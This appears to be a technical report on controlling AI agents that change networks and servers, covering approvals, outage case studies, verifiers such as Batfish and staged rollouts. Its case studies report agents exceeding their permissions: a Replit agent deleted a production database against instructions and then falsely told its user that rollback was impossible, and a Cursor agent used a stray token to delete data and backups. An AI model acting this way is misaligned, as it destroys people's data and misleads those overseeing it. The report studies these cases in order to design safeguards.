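Fewer approval requests don't automatically lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote standing rules for classes of action such as spending money and deleting files. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. The rule-writers had chosen "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. Yan assigned later recruits only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised,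 and a session of 18 actions is too short to produce much fatigue. Still, an "ask me" rule only postpones the decision, so "forbid" is safer for changes that should never happen.

Software can also filter the requests that people see. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment. Willison, a software developer, accepts that it works better than constant approval requests but points out that it still lets 11% through. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automatic review interrupts users in about 7% of chats. These checks are AI models themselves and can fail on unfamiliar commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include the firewall rule.

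### Testing approvers and adding a second one

A company could measure how often its own approvers catch errors by sending them test requests it knows are bad. If they caught 40 of 50, their true catch rate would probably be between two thirds and nine tenths. The software must display these requests without being able to carry them out, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the displayed text changed.

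Testing reviewers with planted approval requests might also keep them alert, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the experiment didn't use planted approval requests. The share of defects programmers fixed also rose from 28% to 51% in the second half of the experiment, after they had seen their earlier results. Practice may explain part of the gain, but telling approvers what they missed takes little effort.

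For the riskiest changes, a second person can review the request. Half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they require additional human review for high-risk changes, but the survey didn't measure whether it works. If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, together they catch 75%. They will catch fewer if both rely on the same misleading summary, or if each assumes the other has checked carefully.

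A second check may add little when the first has already caught the easier errors. In Anthropic's figures, the testers caught 14% of dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that the automatic check missed. A second reviewer is likely to add more by working from different evidence. For the firewall rule, one engineer could examine the configuration while the person responsible for order processing checks which connections that service needs, before either sees the other's opinion.

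## What have past outages shown about automated and rushed changes?

Between 2024 and 2026, AI agents, conventional automation and people under pressure made changes that took down running systems. Most of the cases with detailed accounts involved a missing or faulty guardrail, which is a limit that ordinary software enforces and an AI model cannot override. The failures caused by AI agents were much smaller than the largest ones caused by conventional automation, probably because companies had given agents less to control.

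### AI agents that deleted running systems

The first widely known case occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming service. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the production database, which served the live application and held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. According to Lemkin, who posted about the experiment while it was under way, the agent then told him that a rollback (returning a system to its recorded state from before a change) was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

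The ban on changes was only text in the conversation, and Replit's software still let the agent write to the production database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from production ones, which protects the live data even if an agent ignores its instructions. The false statement about the rollback could have done more harm if Lemkin had believed it, so staff dealing with a failure should check the backups themselves rather than ask the agent that caused it.

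In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Unnamed employees told the newspaper that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access permissions, not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that any other tool, or a command typed by hand, could have caused the same problem.

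Amazon explained why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper explained why somebody's permissions led to a deletion that day. An engineer may hold excessive permissions for years without harm because they would never delete a running service to fix a small fault, but an agent using the same permissions may do so on its first attempt. Amazon afterwards required peer review for access to production systems, which limits both engineers and agents.

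Two cases from 2026 show how a deletion can also destroy the backups. In February, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to manage the site's cloud equipment. His new computer lacked the file listing what already existed, so the agent created duplicates. During the clean-up, the agent received the old file, which described the whole live site, and ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it. This deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS found another copy and restored it after about a day. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection and stopped letting the agent run such commands, so it could only advise on those changes.

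Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, said in April that an AI agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a password problem stopped it. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The volume held both the database and its backups, and the most recent separate copy was three months old. Customers lost their recent bookings until Railway recovered the data. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but Railway's system accepted it for any action, including deletion.

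An approval step might have prevented this deletion, but only if the request had made clear that the volume belonged to the live service. A token that could only manage web addresses would have stopped it without relying on anyone to notice the mistake. A delay between the delete request and the deletion, which Railway introduced afterwards, would also have stopped it.

AI systems that only advise have also contributed to failures. In March 2026, responding to reports about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that in one recent incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal page. The engineer could have rejected the advice but may have had no reason to doubt it.

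### Automation without a language model

The largest of these failures, on 19 July 2024, did not involve a language model. The security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to the Windows computers that ran its protection software. The file described a new kind of suspicious behaviour to detect. It required the software to examine a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, so it read memory past the end of the input list and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million machines, including some at airlines, banks and hospitals. The insurance analysts Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at \$5.4 billion.

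CrowdStrike checked the file before release, but the checking program had an error and passed it, according to the company's root-cause analysis of August 2024. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the mismatch had stayed hidden. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to wait for them, but it sent data files to everyone at once. Releasing the data files in stages too would have revealed the crash on a few machines first. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

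CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a machine that crashes every time it starts can't download a correction. Staff had to start many of the machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took six days for about 97% of the affected machines to come back. A company that relies on rollback therefore has to ask whether the affected machines could still receive it.

The case also shows that a high success rate offers little assurance when one mistake can reach every machine. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, told a US House committee that the company released 10 to 12 such updates a day and that AI had made no decision in the process. At ten a day, one disastrous update in a year would still leave a success rate of 99.97%, which is above the 99.81% that an acting system needed in the earlier cost example, where a mistake cost \$1,000,000. With losses in the billions,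 no achievable success rate would have justified sending the file to everyone at once.

At AWS, two copies of the same program undid each other's work on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS uses software to maintain its DNS records, which translate a service's name into its machines' numerical addresses. One program writes plans for these records, and three copies of a second program apply them, so the work continues if one copy fails. According to AWS's summary of the event, one copy had become unusually slow. By the time it applied its old plan, another copy had already applied a newer one and begun deleting outdated plans. The clean-up then deleted the plan that the slow copy had just put into use, which removed every address in the Northern Virginia region for DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on.

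The slow copy checked whether its plan was newer than the one in use only at the start of the job, and the result was out of date by the time it made the change. The same can happen to an AI agent that spends an hour analysing a network. In the patching example, another engineer might alter the firewall after the agent has read its configuration, so software should repeat the check immediately before the change takes effect. Having a person approve each change would probably not have prevented the AWS failure, because each step looked correct on its own.

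The automation couldn't repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand after a little over two and a half hours. Connection errors elsewhere in the region continued until about 14 hours after the outage began. The service that rents out virtual servers had built up a backlog too large to clear. Automatic health checks, meant as a safeguard, made the shortage worse by wrongly marking working equipment as faulty and taking it out of use. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault, and announced a limit on how much equipment the health checks could remove at once.

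### The patches before November 2026

By autumn 2026, AI models were finding security flaws faster than companies were used to repairing them. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

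Some warnings left little room for testing. On 21 October, US agencies urged organisations to immediately update PHP, a programming language used on many websites, or take the affected systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). The US National Security Agency published its own advice on the patches, titled *NSA Advisory*. Some organisations chose to go offline, and EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026) lists Dutch authorities, the operator of a Finnish job site and the European Patent Office among those that restricted services that day. It also reports that, according to OpenAI, a security firm had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to help find one of the two PHP flaws.

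Between 12 and 17 November, failures disrupted Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, online banking, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA). Apple's App Store and music service also went down, after what the company called an internal update. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state and national security adviser, said there was no evidence of an attack and that the causes differed (Associated Press, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*).

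### The NSA's network

The NSA's outage has the clearest link to patching. On 17 November its classified internal network, NSANet, stopped working properly. In a statement that day the NSA blamed "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its most important capabilities remained available, but it gave no technical cause. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that many organisations were patching old systems and that some trouble was to be expected as they took them down and brought them back. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Clayton and several other sources traced the outage to the patching of PHP.

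The disruption lasted three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Clayton as saying that patching had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected". On 20 November an agency spokesperson confirmed that conditions were normal again, although some buildings still opened late. An unnamed source had said on 18 November that the network was running but that logging in put the heaviest load on it, so the agency staggered employees' arrival times (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*).

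If the agency was installing the patches it had recommended in October, it was doing so almost four weeks after recommending them. That is close to the longer of the two waiting periods that Beattie and colleagues proposed, and it should have been long enough for other users to report a generally faulty patch. But an organisation can't learn from other users' reports how a patch will affect its own unusual or outdated systems. Restarting a copy of those systems, or patching a few of them first, would have been a better test. The source's remark about logins suggests that the test should also include many people logging back in at once.

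It isn't known whether AI found the flaw the agency was repairing, but it is plausible, because GPT-5.6 Sol helped with one of the two October flaws. Neither Clayton nor the agency said that an AI system had chosen or installed the patch.

### The banks

The evidence about the banks is weaker and partly anonymous. On 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble reaching their accounts, and customers of other banks had trouble sending money to those accounts. The bank's spokesman attributed this to "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system" and ruled out an attack (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). The bank expected to restore services by the end of the day.

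The *Washington Sun* then gave a broader explanation. According to Stanciuc's summary, three people familiar with private conversations told the paper that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed repairs for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini much the same about the NSA and the banks. Warner's own statement was more cautious. He described great pressure to install patches immediately, often all at once, but added that investigators still needed to find out what had caused the incidents.

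Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check published on 18 November, rated the newspaper's claim misleading because the official explanations contradicted it. "Contradicted" seems too strong, since the public and private accounts could both be true. Installing patches is routine maintenance, and a patch can introduce a software bug. Six days after the fact-check, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said publicly that real-time AI security patching was behind the recent banking failures (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

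Moynihan's remark puts a named executive behind the main claim, which had rested on anonymous sources. But he doesn't run JPMorgan Chase, which had the most visible failure and has not publicly named a patch. "AI patching" could mean that people installed patches for flaws that AI had found, or that AI systems installed the patches. Patching is a likely cause of some of the banks' trouble, but there is no public evidence that an AI system acted alone.

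### Microsoft and air traffic control

Rushed patches explain Microsoft's failure less well. It also seems to be the only November case with a detailed published root-cause report. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the failure to a dormant Windows defect that existed only in a configuration used by the company's email service. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of available servers, traffic from another Microsoft product had moved onto the rest, and North American use was at its daily peak. The system could normally handle all three conditions together, but under this load the defect made servers stop responding. The email service was down for almost 24 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

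Taking servers out of service for maintenance can be safe one day and dangerous another, depending on what else is happening. The report's summary describes this risk, which applies whether a person or an AI schedules the patches, but doesn't mention a rushed security patch. A test on a standard copy of Windows would have missed the defect, because the standard version doesn't contain it. A trial on servers with the email service's own configuration, under peak load, might have found it.

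The air traffic control outage of 13 November is harder to judge. The US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for about five hours, and its page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, refers only to a "technical problem" at about 3:30 p.m. Unnamed sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the control system had caused a restart and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). It is unclear whether the update was a security patch, and the CBS account does not mention AI.

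### Who was too fast?

People who work in the industry disagree about what went wrong in November. Amit Shah, the head of an AI company, told Forlini that AI can find a flaw in seconds without predicting what the repair will break, and that the person approving the patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". This matches the experiments in which approvers missed errors because they lacked information. But Shah didn't show that this happened at the NSA or a bank, and Forlini notes that outsiders don't know what information the AI tools gave staff.

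Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, accepts that staff don't always have time to test every patch but sees the disruption as a phase companies have to go through. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack rather than letting it collapse. The comparison is fair if an unpatched flaw is likely to lead to a break-in. But attackers never exploit most flaws, so installing 1,400 fixes as urgently as the few that need it exposes a company to many more faulty changes and adds little protection.

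Both men say discovery has become faster but testing has not. That strengthens the earlier case for automating patch preparation before removing the approver.

### The guardrail each case lacked

For each case, the table lists the guardrail most likely to have stopped the change or limited the harm. The entries for the NSA and air traffic control are guesses, because neither organisation has published a full technical account. JPMorgan Chase is missing because its explanation doesn't identify a change.

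| Case | What made the change | Most useful guardrail | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | AI agent | No write access to the production database | Stops it |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | AI agent with an engineer's permissions | Permissions limited to the task | Stops it |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | AI agent | Protection against deletion | Stops it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | AI agent | Token limited to web addresses; backups stored elsewhere | Stops it; speeds recovery |
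| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Conventional automation | Staged rollout | Contains it |
| AWS DNS, October 2025 | Conventional automation | Repeating the check just before the change; refusing an empty record | Stops it |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | Planned maintenance | Load test on the email service's own configuration | May reveal the defect |
| Air traffic control, November 2026 | Network update, according to unnamed sources | Trial on backup equipment | May contain it |
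| NSA, November 2026 | Patching, according to Clayton | Restart test on a copy; patching in small groups | May contain it |

The agents' failures could mostly be addressed by limiting their access, while conventional automation needs better checks and smaller steps. That difference may not last as agents are given more systems to change. Today's agents have mostly damaged one database or service at a time, but an agent allowed to patch 3,000 machines could send a faulty update to all of them, as CrowdStrike did to its customers, or delete production data, as Replit's agent did. It would need both kinds of protection.

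A table like this looks more reassuring than it should because it is written in hindsight. CrowdStrike had a checking program and AWS had a check for old plans, and a reviewer could have listed both as guardrails the day before they failed. Some of the recommended protections also have drawbacks. Protection against deletion hinders legitimate clean-up, and a slower rollout leaves some machines open to attack for longer.

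The cases are also a poor sample. They became known because the damage was large, a customer complained in public or somebody told a newspaper. A firewall that an agent opened too far without anyone noticing, or a patch that a company reversed within ten minutes, would probably not appear among them. People also cause serious failures without AI, as the Canadian telephone company Rogers did with a configuration change in 2022. There is no public count of the changes that went well, either. Meyers' figure of 10 to 12 updates a day gives a rough idea for one product, but no company seems to have published how many production changes its AI agents make, or how often its engineers' changes fail on the same systems. Without both numbers, we can't tell from these outages whether agents are more dangerous than the people they replace.

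## Which checks should a change pass before it is carried out?

A company can use ordinary software to check each change an AI system proposes and reject bad ones before any equipment carries them out. Good checks can partly make up for an inaccurate system. In the earlier cost example, a system that was right 95.9% of the time, barely accurate enough to advise, could act alone if checks stopped about 96% of its wrong changes and none of its right ones. Nobody seems to have published the share of wrong changes that a full set of checks stops, so a company would have to measure this for its own checks.

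### Permissions

An AI system that changes the network needs its own account rather than an engineer's. The company can then restrict the system without restricting the engineer, see which changes the system made, and shut it off without locking anyone out.

*Architecture and Requirements for Autonomous Agent Observability, Control and Intervention* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, would let companies restrict an agent to particular devices, tools and individual settings. It also separates reading, proposing, validating, approving and executing into five roles, each with its own credentials, so an agent that proposes a firewall rule cannot also approve it.

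Permissions should also expire. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes short-lived credentials with narrow access as current best practice. For the firewall rule in the patching example, the agent might receive a credential that works on one firewall for one hour. A thief who found it the next day could not use it. But a credential that expires too soon can interrupt a job halfway.

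Permissions limit where an agent can make changes, but they don't ensure that the changes are right. An agent with permission to edit firewall rules can still write a disastrous one. Companies also struggle to set permissions in advance, because those that suit a typical job are too narrow for unusual ones. This tempts companies to grant more access than most jobs need.

### Permitted actions, protected systems and allowed values

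The next check compares the proposed action with a fixed list. In Smith and Palin's design, developers write a catalogue of actions the software can perform, and the company chooses which of them the agent may use without approval. A list of forbidden actions overrides both. The software discards any proposed action that is not in the catalogue, so an agent with no general command line cannot delete a production database unless someone has added deletion to the catalogue.

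Actions that are each permitted can still do harm in combination. Suppose two servers share the order processing, and the agent may take a server out of service to patch it. If it takes out both at once, order processing stops. A rule that one of the two must stay in service would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the problem and writes the rule beforehand.

Some systems should be off limits whatever the action. Smith and Palin protect the interfaces (connection points) that engineers use to manage a device, and its loopback interfaces, whose addresses belong to the device itself rather than to one of its cables. If a change disables these, engineers may be unable to log in and undo it.

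The software recognises protected interfaces partly by name. It treats any name that begins with "lo" as a loopback interface, so it also protects an ordinary link called "london-2", which is harmless. But a management connection with a name it doesn't recognise has no protection unless somebody has listed it. The check also covers only direct changes, so it doesn't catch an edit to another router that blocks the path to a protected interface.

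Software can also check the values in a permitted action. OSPF, a protocol that an organisation's routers use to share routes, gives each link a cost, and routers prefer the path with the lowest total. Smith and Palin treat costs from 1 to 65,534 as valid but recommend human approval for 65,535, which has a special meaning in the protocol. They also reject commands aimed at "all peers" instead of one named neighbour.

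A company could require the firewall rule to name one destination address and one port (a number that identifies a service), and reject the word "any". This check would stop a rule that is far too broad, but not one that names a single wrong address, such as the false download server in the earlier attack. To catch that, the software would have to compare the address with a record that the attacker cannot edit.

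### Conflicts and timing

A correct change can fail because somebody else is working on the same device or because the plan is out of date. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues require an agent to obtain a lock before it starts. The lock records its owner, the equipment it covers and when it expires, and other agents must wait or give up. They also confine agents to maintenance windows and require them to check that their information is still current. Software should repeat this check immediately before the change, as the AWS outage showed.

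A lock stops only the people and programs that check for it. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that changes made outside the normal process are common in most networks. For example, an engineer who logs in directly to the firewall may never see the agent's lock.

Smith and Palin also stop automatic changes while routers seem to be recalculating their routes after a failure, because further changes could make the network less stable. Two critical alarms of certain kinds in the same monitoring cycle trigger this rule. The rule prevents the agent from helping during some of the worst failures.

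### A test on a copy

The company can then try the change on a copy of the affected system. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting agents to a digital twin, an emulated network on which the agents can assess a change's impact. If the copy runs the manufacturer's own software, the test can show that a firewall rejects a command or fails to restart. For a server, the copy can be a restored backup.

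Brown and colleagues note that emulated networks and physical labs are hard to scale to the size of a real network. A test on a copy of the network also covers only the connections that somebody tries. If nobody tries to log in to a certain router, the test will not show that the change blocks logins there.

### How a verifier works

A verifier can examine every possible connection because it calculates where traffic would go instead of sending any. The best-documented one is Batfish, which many large companies use. Brown and colleagues, who developed it, describe four stages.

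First, Batfish reads the configurations of all devices and translates them from each manufacturer's language into a common form. Second, it simulates the exchange of routes between routers until the routes stop changing. The simulation relies on assumptions about which links are working and which routes neighbouring networks announce. It produces a forwarding table for each device, which shows where the device would send traffic for each destination.

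Third, Batfish tests requirements such as "engineers can log in to this router". It cannot try packets, the small units in which networks carry data, one at a time. The addresses, ports and protocol number in a packet take up 104 bits, which allows about $2 \times 10^{31}$ combinations. Batfish therefore handles whole sets of packets as logical formulas. Let $P_v$ be the set of packets that can reach a point $v$ in the network, and $L_{uv}$ the set that the routes and filters let through from $u$ to $v$. For every point after the starting point:

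$$P_v = \bigcup_{u \to v} \left(P_u \cap L_{uv}\right)$$

Batfish calculates the set of packets that can reach each point in the network, which are those that reached any neighbouring point and could pass from there. It repeats the calculation until no set changes. In the fourth stage, it explains a failed requirement with an example of a packet that gets through and one that doesn't, along with the rules each one encountered.

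On a network of 2,735 devices, the calculation and 100 such tests took about five minutes on a laptop. On a campus network of 75 devices, they took less than half a minute. The example company has 40 devices, so it could run a verifier before even an urgent change.

### A firewall rule that locks out the engineers

Suppose three routers are linked to one another. R1 and R2 serve the offices, and R3 connects to the internet. The R1–R2 and R2–R3 links each have an OSPF cost of 1. The R1–R3 link is a slow backup line with a cost of 10. Engineers behind R1 manage R3 by logging in to its loopback address on port 22.

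An agent must keep laptops off the internet until they are patched. The laptops still need to reach the download server, so the agent attaches a list of permitted traffic to R2's link towards R3. The list's only line lets office machines reach the download server on port 443. On many devices, such a list ends with an unwritten rule that drops all other traffic, so the laptops lose the rest of the internet, as the agent intended.

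The change would pass the earlier checks. The agent may edit R2, the action is on its list, the line names one address and one port, and nothing touches R3's loopback interface. But the verifier first calculates that R1 reaches R3 through R2, at a cost of 2, rather than over the direct line at a cost of 10. It then follows the engineers' login packets to R2 and compares them with what the new list permits:

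$$\{\text{engineers to R3, port 22}\} \cap \{\text{offices to download server, port 443}\} = \varnothing$$

The engineers have lost their management connection because no login packet reaches R3. The list filters only traffic passing through R2, so the routers still exchange routes over that link and R1 does not switch to the backup line.

A second line that permits their login solves the problem, but only while all the links work.

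| Requirement | Before | One-line list | Two-line list | Two-line list, R2–R3 link down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can log in to R3 | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Laptops can reach the download server | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Laptops cannot reach other outside addresses | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |

When the R2–R3 link fails, traffic takes the backup line, which has no list. The verifier finds this only if somebody asks it to analyze the network with that link down. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues), the original Batfish paper, simulated the failure of each interface in turn for two university networks, 199 interfaces in one and 279 in the other.

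### What a verifier can miss

The one-line change would have passed if nobody had listed the engineers' login as a requirement. Comparing the network before and after a change reduces this danger. *Network Analysis with Parametric NetKAT* (2026) describes a Batfish query that compares two versions of a network and reports differences in where packets can go. In the example, the query would report the lost login along with all the outside addresses that the laptops were meant to lose access to, so someone still has to separate the intended differences from the rest.

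The comparison also keeps old faults from blocking new changes. Brown and colleagues found errors whenever they ran Batfish on a network that had evolved over years, and engineers often left them alone because repairs carry risks too. If a change could pass only when the network had no errors, every change to such a network would be rejected, so the check should reject only changes that make something worse.

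Tests that look thorough can leave much of a configuration unchecked. In *Test Coverage for Network Configurations* (2022), a test of every main forwarding rule in the US research network Internet2 covered only 41% of the configuration. Some of the rest may matter only after a link fails or a neighbouring network announces a new route.

Requirements can also be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B of hosts" has at least four meanings, depending on whether it refers to all or some of the machines in each set. If the wording is too strict, the verifier reports harmless violations, such as the network blocking packets with forged addresses. An engineer can dismiss such a report, but an AI system that makes changes itself has to abandon a good change or call a person.

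Batfish also relies on a model of each device, and manufacturers don't document everything their devices do. Brown and colleagues give the example of what a router does with incoming routes when its configuration refers to an undefined filter. They compare Batfish with real device software to find errors in the model, but this doesn't guarantee that the model is right. Fogel and colleagues note that Batfish cannot detect bugs in the router itself.

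A change can cause an outage partway through even if the final configuration is correct. One engineer expected to change two devices, but found after repeated tests with Batfish that ten needed changes. If an agent edits ten devices one after another, the network passes through nine intermediate states, and a verifier that checks only the final configuration could miss an outage in any of them.

Most of this experience comes from engineers. Bilal and colleagues note that a proven verifier can justify a check, but that this doesn't show an AI agent has used the verifier successfully. In the one direct test described earlier, access to a verifier greatly reduced the damage that agents did. Agents' changes may also be easier to check in one respect. Brown and colleagues name manual work as the main obstacle to verification, because the exact change often doesn't exist until an engineer types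 it into the router. A company can require an agent to submit its change as a file first.

### Additional checks for patches

Patches need checks of their own because a verifier reads only network configurations. It can show that a server will still be reachable after a patch, but not that the order-processing software will start.

Software should first compare the agent's list of machines with an independent one, for example from the deployment tool or from the equipment that assigns network addresses. If $T$ is the agent's list and $E$ the independent list of machines that need the patch, both differences should be empty:

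$$T \setminus E = \varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad E \setminus T = \varnothing$$

The first difference contains machines that the agent selected wrongly, and the second contains those it forgot. Comparing totals isn't enough, because an agent that forgets twelve laptops and wrongly adds twelve servers will still have exactly 3,000 machines. If both lists come from the same faulty inventory, the test won't catch the inventory's errors.

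The dependency check looks for programs that rely on whatever the patch replaces. Installation software can check the dependencies a program's manufacturer has declared, but a program written in-house may have none declared. The company should therefore install the patch on a copy of each important server, restart the copy and place a test order. The November outages suggest that the test should also use a realistic load and the server's own unusual settings.

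Other software should also confirm that there is a recent backup before the agent can act. A message that the backup job finished is weak evidence, and successfully restoring the backup to a spare machine is much stronger evidence. The backup must be stored where the agent's credentials can't delete it, unlike at PocketOS. Even then, a backup taken at midnight will lack the orders that arrived afterwards.

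### Smith and Palin's framework

Smith and Palin's March 2026 draft combines many of these checks for AI systems that repair faults on routers, switches and similar devices. The model only proposes actions, and the software blocks an action if any of the checks on it stops working.

Each action may affect only one target, such as one interface. The agent can take up to five actions an hour by default and never more than 20. It may not attempt a repair in which later steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones. It must stop making changes if it loses contact with the model, its log or the people it should notify. Automatic action is off by default, and a person has to change two separate settings to turn it on. The agent cannot change any of these limits itself.

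The agent must do nothing and call a person when it is uncertain. Smith and Palin reason that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. That is plausible for many network faults, but less so for a security patch when attacks are already under way. The rule is also hard to enforce because their draft sets no threshold for uncertainty. It recommends telling the model to suggest human intervention when unsure, but an overconfident model will suggest it too rarely.

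The draft lets an agent do little on its own. The agent can clear counters, ask a neighbouring router to resend its routes, restart a connection, or switch an interface on or off. Even a change to an OSPF cost needs approval under the default settings. Smith and Palin forbid the agent to change firmware (the software built into a device) or other software images, so it could not patch network devices unattended, even to fix urgent flaws. They also forbid changes to access control lists, which define permitted and blocked traffic, so an engineer would have to add the firewall rule in the running example.

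The draft doesn't cover laptops and servers. If a company applied the same limits to them, patching 3,000 machines one at a time would take 25 days at five an hour, or just over six days at 20 an hour. By then, attackers might already be exploiting the flaw the patch was meant to fix. The limits suit occasional repairs better than large rollouts.

The draft reports no tests of the framework. Smith and Palin submitted it as individuals, and it is not an IETF standard. It expired in September 2026, and no second version seems to have appeared. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues cover similar ground in a separate draft, last updated on 16 November 2026, which also has no formal standing. They would cap the number of devices, links and customers that one action can affect, but they don't ban firmware updates.

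### The checks on the patching job

A company could borrow from both drafts. For the job with 3,000 machines and one firewall rule, the settings might look like this.

| Check | Firewall rule | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | One firewall, for one hour | Deployment tool only, for this patch |
| Permitted actions | Add one line to the list of permitted traffic | Install a signed patch and restart |
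| Protected systems | Management and logging connections | Backup servers, and payroll servers on payday |
| Allowed values | One address from the manufacturer's record, one port | No more than 50 machines per request |
| Conflicts and timing | Lock the firewall and reread its configuration | No other job on the same machine |
| Test on a copy | Load the rule on an emulated firewall | Restart a copied server and place a test order |
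| Verifier | Only the download server becomes reachable | Not applicable |
| Patch checks | Not applicable | Compare machine lists, check dependencies, confirm backups |

Batfish's *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes* calls such edits "one of the riskiest updates to a network", so the company might still have an engineer approve the rule but let the agent patch the laptops without approval. Either way, a rejected change should go to an engineer with the reason for the rejection, because an agent that can keep rewording its request may eventually find a version that passes the checks but is still wrong.

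### Do strict lists defeat the purpose?

Language models appeal to companies because they can respond to situations that nobody planned for. Smith and Palin mention this as an advantage over older automation, which follows prewritten rules, but they restrict the agent to a fixed catalogue of actions. A critic could reasonably ask why a company would then need AI.

Some jobs don't need an AI agent. If a simple rule can choose browser updates as well as a model can, ordinary software is cheaper and more predictable. But even a short list of permitted actions leaves room for judgement when the problem is hard to diagnose. With ten permitted actions and 3,000 machines, an agent has 30,000 possible next steps, and most of them are wrong. If it needs an action that isn't on the list, it can propose the change to an engineer instead of making it.

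Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues also object to fixed rules because the people who write them cannot foresee everything an agent might do. This is a serious problem for lists of forbidden actions, which won't include a new kind of mistake. A list of permitted actions blocks anything that isn't on it, but an agent can still combine permitted steps in harmful ways, which is a good reason to also monitor it while it works.

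A strict list of permitted changes is most limiting in an emergency, when the right response may not be on the list. A company can prepare by adding a few emergency actions that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a laptop. For anything not on the list, the agent will have to call an engineer.

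## How can damage be limited and reversed once a change has begun?

A change can pass every check and still be wrong, because no test copy matches the running network exactly. A company can limit the damage by changing a few machines at a time and stopping at the first sign of trouble. It can often undo a bad change, but rolling it back cannot reverse a data leak, and a machine that no longer starts may need a technician on site.

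### A staged rollout for 3,000 machines

In a staged rollout, a company applies a change to a few machines first and extends it to more only if those stay healthy. The company in the running example might start by patching 50 machines. If all 50 are new laptops in the IT department, it won't learn how the patch affects its servers, so the first group should include different kinds of machines. According to Microsoft's *Windows updates API overview*, Microsoft's update service tries to include diverse hardware and software early in a rollout. The example company should include one of its two order-processing servers in the first group.

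Monitoring software records how these machines normally behave, including crashes, failed requests and memory use. The deployment tool then installs the patch, restarts the machines and waits. The wait should depend on use as well as time, since a laptop that stays closed overnight doesn't test the patch. According to Graphite, which makes code review tools, Amazon typically waits at least one hour after the first machine and 12 hours after the first regional group. Amazon's teams can also require a minimum number of requests before the software evaluates a change.

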